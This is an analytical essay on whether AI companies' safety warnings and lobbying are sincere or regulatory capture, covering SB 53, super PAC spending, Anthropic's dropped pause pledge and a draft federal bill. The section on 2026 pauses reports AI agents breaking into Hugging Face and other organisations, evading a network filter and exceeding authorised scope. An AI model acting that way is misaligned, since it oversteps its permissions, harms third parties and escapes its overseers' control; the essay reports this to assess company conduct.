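On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. About two weeks earlier, California's governor had signed SB 53, and Anthropic was the only major AI company that had publicly supported it.

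Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had backed the state law only because Congress was making no progress. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", and compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine.

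Sacks's claim about start-ups is easier to check than his claim about Anthropic's strategy. SB 53 is poor evidence for the start-up claim, since the law's main duties don't apply to firms with less than $500 million in revenue. He may have been thinking of stricter laws elsewhere, but then he would have to show that Anthropic was responsible for them.

The thresholds do not prove Clark's sincerity either. Anthropic's most serious competitors, such as OpenAI and Google, have far more than $500 million in revenue, so exempting small firms does Anthropic little harm. Anthropic may also gain from a law that requires what it already does. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports a former congressional staffer's view that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that competitors have to spend money to catch up. Anthropic had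 published a safety policy in 2023, before any law required one. But OpenAI and Google had also published such policies before SB 53 passed, so Anthropic's advantage over them was probably small.

The quarrel resumed in August 2026. On a podcast co-hosted by Sacks, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei had predicted Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the accusation of capture, and Amodei replied that his company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier developers down and help smaller competitors. He pointed to exemptions for firms with low revenue or small training budgets and for less capable models. He also acknowledged that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing.

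Sacks then warned against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans apply for driving licences. He predicted that developers would wait for their models to be tested and approved while China moved ahead. This is a reasonable objection to licensing or slow testing, but SB 53 doesn't make developers wait for testing or approval.

Kahn, who covers the dispute for Fortune, thinks Sacks presents a false choice between regulation and competition. San Francisco regulates its restaurants strictly and still has more than 3,000 of them, though Kahn grants that large chains probably find it easier to comply. But unlike opening a restaurant, training a frontier model is something very few companies can afford. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training runs cost a billion dollars. The $10 million in the example above would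 add only 1% to that cost. Still, in a market with so few competitors, a rule that kept out even one more would matter a great deal.

### Two studies of capture

Sacks's accusation implies that companies capture regulation by frightening people. Two studies bear on this, although neither set out to test it.

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. The experts worked in government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. The researchers defined capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a good law that a company lobbied for is not capture. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many worried about the industry's influence.

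The experts said companies exert that influence through agenda-setting (15 interviews), advocacy such as lobbying (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). The agenda-setting they described included companies telling policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China. Most experts feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One of them doubted it because developers had not yet commercialised their products, a reason that is now out of date.

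The sample was small and not random. The interviewer also showed the experts a list of mechanisms before asking which mattered most, which may have led some to mention mechanisms they would not have thought of themselves. The results cover a period before any American law on frontier models was in force.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, used news reports instead. The team, led from Trinity College Dublin, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 articles. Experts had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 came from Reuters in three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two researchers read each article independently, then resolved disagreements by discussion.

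They found 249 instances of the mechanisms. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common was evading the law, for example by disregarding privacy or copyright rules or interpreting them in a contentious way. Forty-nine articles also contained narratives that justified capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including the AI race, came third, ahead of appeals to competitiveness, which appeared in 12. The researchers grouped the recurring narratives under 11 headings, and fear of catastrophe was not one of them.

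These numbers depend heavily on judgment. Before the discussions, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles, and had no mechanism in common in 35. The researchers call their study descriptive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They also urge policymakers to treat the industry's power as "an emergency", which is itself an urgency claim.

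Both studies count against the theory that the industry relies mainly on fear of catastrophe. Companies seem to argue more often that rules will stifle innovation or help China, and they usually want fewer rules. The Dublin result is more striking because one of the periods it covered included the British AI summit of November 2023, where catastrophic risk was a central topic.

But the design may have hidden some cases. The list of mechanisms includes playing down risks but not exaggerating them, so a reader who saw a company using fear to win a licensing law might have filed it under "ethics washing" or not recognised it as capture. The studies also measure how often people notice an argument, and a rare argument may still be effective. So they cannot rule out that a particular company warning of catastrophe is doing so for its own gain. They do suggest that a legislator who is suspicious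 only of such warnings will miss most of the industry's attempts to influence policy.

### Competition from open-weight models

Critics have recently named a more specific commercial motive, competition from open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Many of these models are Chinese, and customers can often run them for less than American companies charge for closed ones. According to Tom's Hardware, a Mozilla report in September 2026 estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. The R Street Institute estimates that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023.

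In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" to ask for slower development just as these models were undercutting American ones. But she believes the companies have real safety concerns as well as "some commercial anxiety".

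Open-weight models also pose a real danger, because people can remove their training to refuse harmful requests and distribute the altered versions. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, says an altered model is no more capable but will answer questions it would have refused before. The developer of a closed model can block a user or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

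Whether closed American developers would gain from a remedy depends on what it requires.

| Remedy | Effect on open-weight competitors | Effect on closed American developers |
|---|---|---|
| The same tests for every powerful model before release | They can comply, at some cost | Little advantage |
| A duty to be able to withdraw any model after release | They cannot comply | Large advantage |
| A ban on Chinese models in the United States | Chinese developers lose American customers | Large advantage at home, little abroad |
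| A slowdown by American developers alone | Chinese developers can catch up | Smaller lead, but lower training costs |

The last row counts against the view that calls for a slower pace are a defence against Chinese competition. To protect their lead, American developers would need Chinese developers to slow down as well, or the government to keep Chinese models out. American developers could still save money by slowing down together, which is one reason to examine any request for an antitrust exemption.

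### Why a gain does not show a motive

Almost every rule benefits somebody, and so does the absence of a rule. If a gain were enough to prove a pretext, we would have to accuse both sides of most disputes, including Sacks, a venture capitalist who invests in technology companies. Even a sincere company is unlikely to propose a law that would bankrupt it, so Anthropic's proposals will probably suit it fairly well whatever its motives.

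Stigler used a better test when he discussed oil. If the purpose of the import quotas had been national defence, he argued, a tariff would have served it more cheaply, because the Treasury would have received the money that went to the refiners. He was looking for a feature of the remedy that the official reason could not explain. To apply this test to an AI law, we can compare the company's proposal with an alternative that reduces the danger equally but benefits the company less. If a developer insisted on expensive reports even from firms whose models could not do serious harm, a wish to burden competitors would explain this better than a fear of catastrophe would. But an odd feature may also result from haste, compromise or bad drafting.

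A legislator can apply the same test to a company directly by proposing an amendment that removes the company's gain but keeps the protection. The amendment might exempt small firms that train only weak models, or pay for the tests small firms need. A company that wants the law for safety has little reason to object, while one that wants the commercial advantage may stop supporting the law. The legislator learns more from a refusal than from an acceptance, because an insincere company can also accept, especially if it expects the bill to fail.

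## Comparing what companies say with what they do

A legislator who proposes an amendment has to wait for the company's answer, but the largest developers have already lobbied, donated money, made and withdrawn promises, and sometimes stopped their own work. Each of these acts is evidence of a company's motives. How strong that evidence is depends on what the company gave up, and on what a company that didn't believe its own warnings would have done in the same position.

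### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it is free to send, commits the speaker to nothing, and cannot be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much a listener can learn from such messages when the speaker has different interests.

Suppose the seriousness of a danger is a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. The public responds in proportion to the danger it believes in, but the company wants a response 5 points stronger than the danger deserves. It can't credibly report an exact number, because the public would expect it to exaggerate. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the most it can convey is whether the danger is below about 13, between 13 and 47, or above 47. If it wants 10 extra points, it can convey only whether the danger is above or below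 30. If it wants 25 or more, the public learns nothing from what it says.

The bands get wider towards the alarming end, so a company that gains from alarm tells us much more when it calls a danger small than when it calls one large. The opposite is true for a company that gains from calm. In the model, the public knows how far the company's interests differ from its own, but in practice people have to guess.

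Altman's public statements show how hard it is to judge sincerity from words alone. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a September 2024 essay, the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. Two years later he warned the Security Council about losing control of the future. He could have sincerely revised his estimate of the risk each time or tailored a sales pitch to each audience.

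A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere speaker would not find worth copying. The idea comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, an employer would pay 2 for an able worker and 1 for a less able one, but can't tell them apart. Getting a degree takes effort equivalent to 1.5 in pay for the less able worker and 0.75 for the able one. If a degree raises pay from 1 to 2, only the able worker gains by getting one. The degree then identifies the able worker, even if he learned nothing useful.

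The signal works because earning the degree is a greater burden for one worker than for the other. A sincere developer and an insincere one would lose the same revenue in a two-month pause, but the sincere one also values the reduction in danger, so it loses less on balance. If the pause brings publicity worth more than the lost revenue, the insincere developer will pause too, and outsiders can't use the pause to tell them apart.

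### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical developer asks for a safety law. It is sincere if it asks because of the danger, and insincere if it asks for commercial gain. A listener starts with even odds that the developer is sincere. For each of its acts, he estimates the probability that a sincere developer would do the same and the probability that an insincere one would, then divides the first by the second.

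| Act | If sincere | If insincere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays its best model by two months | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| Publicly supports the law | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Privately asks officials to narrow the law | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Donates to a group that campaigns for the law | 45% | 30% | 1.5 |

He then multiplies:

odds = 1 × 4 × 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of about 86%.

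Suppose he then learns that the delayed model was unreliable and that customers would have complained. An insincere developer would have delayed such a model in perhaps 50% of cases, so the ratio for the delay falls from 4 to 1.2, and the probability that the developer is sincere falls to 64%.

Multiplying the ratios is also wrong if the acts are connected, because each ratio has to be estimated given the acts already counted. A developer that has publicly supported a law may well pay for the campaign too, whatever its motives. If we learn nothing new from the donation once we know about the support, its ratio is 1. With that correction alone the probability is 80%, and with both corrections it is 55%, barely above the listener's starting probability.

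Listeners will disagree about the numbers, but they can use the arithmetic to see which disagreements matter. In this case, finding out why the developer delayed its model is more useful than arguing about the donation.

### Lobbying in Brussels and California

In June 2023, Altman had just spent a month touring world capitals and calling for global regulation of AI. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published that month, describes documents TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. OpenAI had asked officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as "high risk" under the planned AI Act, a label that carried strict duties on transparency and human oversight. It also opposed an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for human work, and wanted exceptions for some uses in schools and hiring.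 The text the European Parliament approved in June left out the amendment and gave the makers of powerful models a shorter list of duties.

This lobbying cost OpenAI little and promised to save it money, so it counts against the company. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but opposed proposals to make them the legal minimum.

The dates weaken the charge of hypocrisy. OpenAI sent its main paper in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman suggested licences to the Senate. A company could consistently want light rules for GPT-3 and licences for its more capable successors. Altman's remark in May 2023 that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act is harder to excuse, though he soon withdrew it. The documents are decent evidence that OpenAI didn't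 want regulation of its existing products, but weak evidence about whether it feared future ones.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, is a better test because it covered only very powerful models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government.

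Anthropic offered to support the bill only if Wiener amended it, and asked him to stop the state from suing developers before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted many of its changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he wasn't certain. Elon Musk supported the bill although it would have applied to his company, xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

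Kwon's preference for federal rules is a legitimate reason to oppose a state bill, and we can check it against what OpenAI did in Washington. In 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership there and warned against state rules. Its executives began pressing harder for federal safety rules only in 2026, so in 2024 OpenAI probably cared more about avoiding regulation than about making it federal. Anthropic accepted some burden but first negotiated to reduce it, so its lukewarm support is slight evidence of sincerity. Musk had warned about AI for a decade, but xAI was also behind its competitors and might have gained if they had slowed down.

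Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required less of developers than SB 1047. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they followed the European Union's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, but it already published a safety policy, so the bill required little change from it. Support for SB 53 is weaker evidence of a company's sincerity than support for SB 1047 was, because an insincere company could support a mild law without giving up much.

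### Election money

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American federal elections. Those funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's support.

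*Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported in February that Leading the Future planned advertisements on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, which might not mention AI. The group's targets are better evidence of its aims. It spent over $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on frontier models, in a June Democratic primary. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October, only 5% of the industry's direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Money spent on a safe seat is more likely to win a politician's goodwill than to change the result.

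Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) contrasts the gift with OpenAI's calls for federal safety rules, since the group opposes regulations that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI replied that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. It also says it isn't affiliated with the group, but OpenAI's head of global policy helped to conceive the group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Altman gave nothing but defended those who gave, saying in June that "we have to be able to fight back" against competitors' money (Birnbaum, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform*).

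The gift is fairly strong evidence about Brockman, because he could have supported a group that wanted strict federal rules. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI. The Brockmans later backed out of giving another $25 million. Brockman called the committee a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). He may have changed his mind about regulation, or the first gift may have become embarrassing.

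Anthropic gave Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network, $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that the nonprofit could not use either gift to influence any candidate's election. It also said governments should ultimately be able to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That power could cost a frontier developer far more than SB 53 does.

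Even an insincere company with Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion could easily afford to donate $40 million, which is less than six hours' revenue. The ban on election use also matters less than it seems, because a donor who pays for a group's public education may free other money for its campaigns. But Public First Action isn't simply a front for Anthropic. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had raised over $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic's share was still $20 million. The donations count slightly in Anthropic's favour, mainly because of what Anthropic asked for.

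### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, twelve days after announcing its first gift to Public First Action, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that lacks this commitment.

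Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic used this urgency claim about a race to exempt itself from its own rule.

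The change freed Anthropic from a pause that might have cost it billions of dollars, but did some damage to its reputation. A sincere company could have made the same choice if it believed that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it gave the promise up as its models were becoming more dangerous, when the promise was most likely to matter. A pledge that no one can enforce is little evidence of a company's intentions until the company has to keep it.

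Zvi gives Anthropic some credit in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that openly dropping a commitment shows more integrity than quietly breaking it later or changing it just before a release. The new policy also provides for risk reports and external review, which outsiders can check more easily than an intention to pause. On balance, the episode is evidence against Anthropic's willingness to make large sacrifices alone. It is weak evidence about whether the company believes in the danger, since Kaplan's argument makes sense only if careful developers are worth having.

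### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work later that year. The August entries below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September entries come from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

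| Date of news | What the company stopped | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment. Its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic: external tests of hacking skills and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
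| 25 September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had evaded a network filter, and others had probed government websites |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests |

Outsiders don't know how much revenue these decisions cost. OpenAI's August pause looks fairly cheap, because the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic stopped only its riskier training, so it probably lost less than it would have in a general pause. OpenAI's September pause was potentially much more expensive, because it had no end date and the company said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards.

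Each of these decisions followed an embarrassing failure. Even an insincere company would want to avoid breaking into other people's computers, especially if it was about to sell shares to the public. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be if the model had worked perfectly and OpenAI had withheld it only because it was too capable.

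The September pause is better evidence. OpenAI had already stopped the training run in which the agent evaded the filter, and it then stopped other work on its most capable models too. A company concerned only with appearances might have done nothing more after stopping the run. The pause is therefore moderate evidence that OpenAI takes the loss of control over its agents seriously.

But OpenAI's three decisions aren't independent evidence. A listener who treated them as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of 2 would go from even odds to 8 to 1. If all three came from one decision not to run agents that OpenAI couldn't contain, the odds should be closer to 2 to 1.

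Amodei claims more broadly that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. A legislator could ask Amodei for a list of these sacrifices, with the date of each and an estimate of what Anthropic gave up.

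### Internal documents and departing staff

Private messages are usually better evidence of belief than speeches, especially if the author wrote them before anyone was considering a law. People have less reason to mislead a colleague than a legislator. A manager who misleads his own engineers about a danger may get a worse product, and he gains no legal exemption.

Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins made many such messages public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to him that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman was therefore already making the race argument before OpenAI existed. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever told the other founders that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that sharing everything was useful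 for recruitment in the meantime. So OpenAI's later secrecy wasn't just an excuse it came up with once it had products to protect, though its early openness was partly a way to attract staff.

Brockman's private notes from 2017, unsealed in January 2026, show mixed motives. He worried whether it would be honest to claim commitment to the nonprofit, and also asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. OpenAI says Musk quoted the notes selectively.

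Such documents mislead mainly because the people who release them choose what to include. OpenAI published Sutskever's message to defend its conduct, while Musk's lawyers chose passages that hurt the company. A reader should ask for the whole exchange and for messages that point the other way. Old messages are also weak evidence of what their author believes ten years later, and executives whose emails have been read out in court may write later ones expecting a judge to see them.

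Departing employees can be even better witnesses if they stand to lose something by speaking. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to equity. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements and said it would not take back their equity.

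Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that his equity would have vested two months later. He had written that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". In Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he accuses both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly.

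If he had wanted only to make money from Anthropic's shares, he would have kept quiet and stayed until November. But he still holds equity in OpenAI, so he could gain if alarm raises the value of AI companies, as some critics think, though he would presumably lose if governments took his advice and stopped development. His post also attracted over 115 million views, and attention is valuable. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but worried that pressure would lead it to do so. His sacrifice is strong evidence of what he believes and some evidence of what his colleagues believe, but he didn't report any hidden misconduct.

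Coxon and Kokotajlo are also not fully independent witnesses, because Kokotajlo says he advised Coxon before the resignation. Executives can't easily cite either man in their defence. In an Associated Press article that the Los Angeles Times republished, Kokotajlo called all the recent talk of caution a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act on the danger. He gave up a great deal because he believes in the danger, and he is still suspicious of the companies' response to it.

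### Common errors

People in the same company may act for different reasons. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Stanciuc points out that Hubinger said this while still employed there. We can't infer from his candour why Anthropic's policy staff want a certain law, or from Brockman's donation why OpenAI's engineers stopped a training run. Before attributing an act to a company, one should find out who decided on it and whether that person also decides which exemptions the company seeks.

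Another error is to count a forced act as voluntary. A company deserves little credit for a pause that its insurers, customers or lawyers would have demanded anyway. Likewise, if a court orders a company to keep a document secret, the secrecy isn't evidence that the company has something to hide. Anyone judging a company should look for what it did beyond what circumstances required. OpenAI's September pause seems to have gone beyond what was required.

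A company's silence is evidence of concealment only to the extent that a company with nothing to hide would have spoken. American securities law limits what a company may say in public when it is preparing to sell shares, and lawyers often advise executives not to comment on an active lawsuit. But if a legislator asks how many safety tests a model failed, and no law or agreement prevents the developer from answering, its silence counts against it. Silence can also make a company look better than it is. Before May 2024, an outsider might have thought that OpenAI's former employees had few complaints, when some had signed away the right to make them.

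## Testing whether the exemption fits the emergency

A company's conduct may reveal its motives, but a legislator still has to decide whether to grant what it asks for. Judges face a similar problem when they suspect that a government has a hidden purpose. They can't observe motives directly, so they look at documents, dates and how well the measure suits its stated aim.

### *Merabishvili v. Georgia*, 2017

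The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict some rights for specified purposes. They may, for example, detain a suspect who would otherwise flee. Article 18 forbids them to apply such a restriction for any other purpose.

Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister of Georgia, was a leader of the opposition when police arrested him in May 2013 on charges that included embezzlement and abuse of power. He later said that guards secretly drove him from prison one night in December to see the chief prosecutor. By his account, the prosecutor offered to free him in return for information about another former prime minister's death and the bank accounts of Mikheil Saakashvili, the former president. The government denied that the meeting took place.

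The European Court of Human Rights ruled that when a government has both a legitimate purpose and a hidden one, it breaches Article 18 only if the hidden purpose is predominant. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including how reprehensible the hidden purpose is, and the predominant purpose can change over time. The Court accepted that Georgia had good reasons to arrest Merabishvili, and was not persuaded that it mainly wanted him out of politics. But the reasons for detaining him had weakened by December, and the Court found, by nine votes to eight, that getting information from him had become the main purpose of his detention.

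The judges allowed themselves to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a sequence of events, so they did not need a confession or secret memo. Merabishvili's story was detailed and consistent. The government had investigated it poorly and could not produce prison video that might have refuted it.

### *Department of Commerce v. New York*, 2019

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the American commerce secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. New York and other states sued, partly because they feared that immigrants would not return the form and that an undercount would reduce their federal funding and seats in Congress.

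The judges could read more than 12,000 pages of additional internal documents, which showed that Ross had wanted the question since shortly after he took office in early 2017, long before the Justice Department requested it. His staff had looked for an agency willing to make the request, and the Justice Department made it only after Ross contacted the attorney general. The department then turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

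Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of five to four, called the stated reason "contrived" and sent the decision back to the department. He accepted that Ross could lawfully have added the question for a genuine reason, and that officials often have unstated political motives as well. The majority rejected Ross's explanation because it didn't match the record of how he had made the decision, without deciding what he really wanted. The administration dropped the question two weeks later.

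### The Siracusa Principles, 1984

In 1984 legal experts met in Siracusa, Sicily, to set out when a government may limit the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Their principles are not binding, but human rights lawyers often use them to judge emergency measures. Under them, a government must justify the limit, show that it answers a pressing need, and use no more restrictive means than the purpose requires. In a public emergency, measures may be no more severe and last no longer than is strictly necessary, and the legislature should review them promptly and at regular intervals.

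| Test | What someone has to show | What nobody has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Article 18 | A hidden purpose existed and outweighed the official one | That the official purpose was false |
| *Department of Commerce* | The stated reason doesn't match the record | What the real reason was |
| Siracusa Principles | The measure is necessary, narrow and temporary | Anyone's motive |

The Siracusa test is the most useful for AI because outsiders can apply it without internal documents. But it needs care, because the Siracusa Principles require emergency measures to respond to an actual or imminent danger, not merely to the fear of a potential one. That requirement protects people from detention and censorship, but it would also rule out most precautions against AI systems that nobody has built yet. Having to test a model harms a company much less than prison harms a person, so a smaller or more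 distant danger can justify requiring the testing.

All three tests apply to governments. When a company asks for an exemption, the public gives up a protection, so the company should have to justify the request. It should be able to answer five questions:

1. Would the exemption reduce the stated danger?
2. Would a less sweeping measure work as well?
3. When does the exemption expire?
4. Who reviews it, and can the reviewer see the evidence?
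5. What accountability replaces what the public loses?

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the Commerce Department and hire outside evaluators. Anthropic says the draft is a legislative version of the Advanced AI Framework it published in June (Anthropic, 2026).

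Much of the draft adds duties for developers, including Anthropic, but it also contains two exemptions. It would override some state laws, and only a federal judge, acting at the Commerce Department's request, could suspend a developer's model.

### Who is covered

The June framework applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Unlike California's revenue threshold, the budget test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

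David Sacks complained that a lower threshold for frontier models could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). The framework's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but if the draft also keeps the framework's financial thresholds, very few start-ups will meet them. A more serious problem is that a small firm may one day be able to train a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic acknowledged this in June and suggested adding a threshold based on what a model can do.

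### The thresholds for blocking a model

Under Anthropic's proposed bill, a judge could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this leaves out fraud and any model likely to kill only a few people. Under the Siracusa standard, though, an emergency power should be narrow, and ordinary law should deal with fraud.

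Anthropic took the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California law. According to the law firm Akerman, Illinois also uses them, but to define the risks that developers must plan for, and those risks need only be "foreseeable and material". Anthropic's draft uses them to define when the government may stop a model, and the risk must also be imminent. It makes sense to demand more before stopping a model than before requiring a plan. But a terrorist might need months to build a weapon with a model's help, so a judge could decide on the day of release that the risk wasn't imminent. By the time it was, copies of the model might be impossible to recall.

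Zvi argues that the Hugging Face break-in would not have met the threshold. The damage it caused would not have, but the draft concerns the damage a model might cause, and the government could argue that agents that can break into one company could do far worse elsewhere. It would still have to prove this to a judge. A less sweeping rule could let the government impose a brief halt on weaker evidence and require the full threshold for a long one.

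### Commerce and the judge

To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and explain why a less restrictive measure would fail, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. It also quotes Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, who complains that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

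Because of the omission, a judge who follows the draft literally could find that an order would cost more than the disaster it is meant to prevent. The draft defines a catastrophe as $1 billion in damage, and at Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion, two weeks without any sales would cost about $2.5 billion. The judge might not reach that finding, because stopping one model would cost less than stopping all sales, since customers could use other models, and Commerce would already have told the judge about the danger.

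Anthropic has a good reason to want a judge involved. On 12 June the government's export controls forced it to suspend two models, and it restored access only on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. LawAI, a legal research institute, said the episode suddenly created a de facto licensing system. LawAI's Charlie Bullock thinks weakening emergency powers might be sensible if one didn't trust the executive to use them responsibly. A president who disliked a particular developer could easily abuse those powers.

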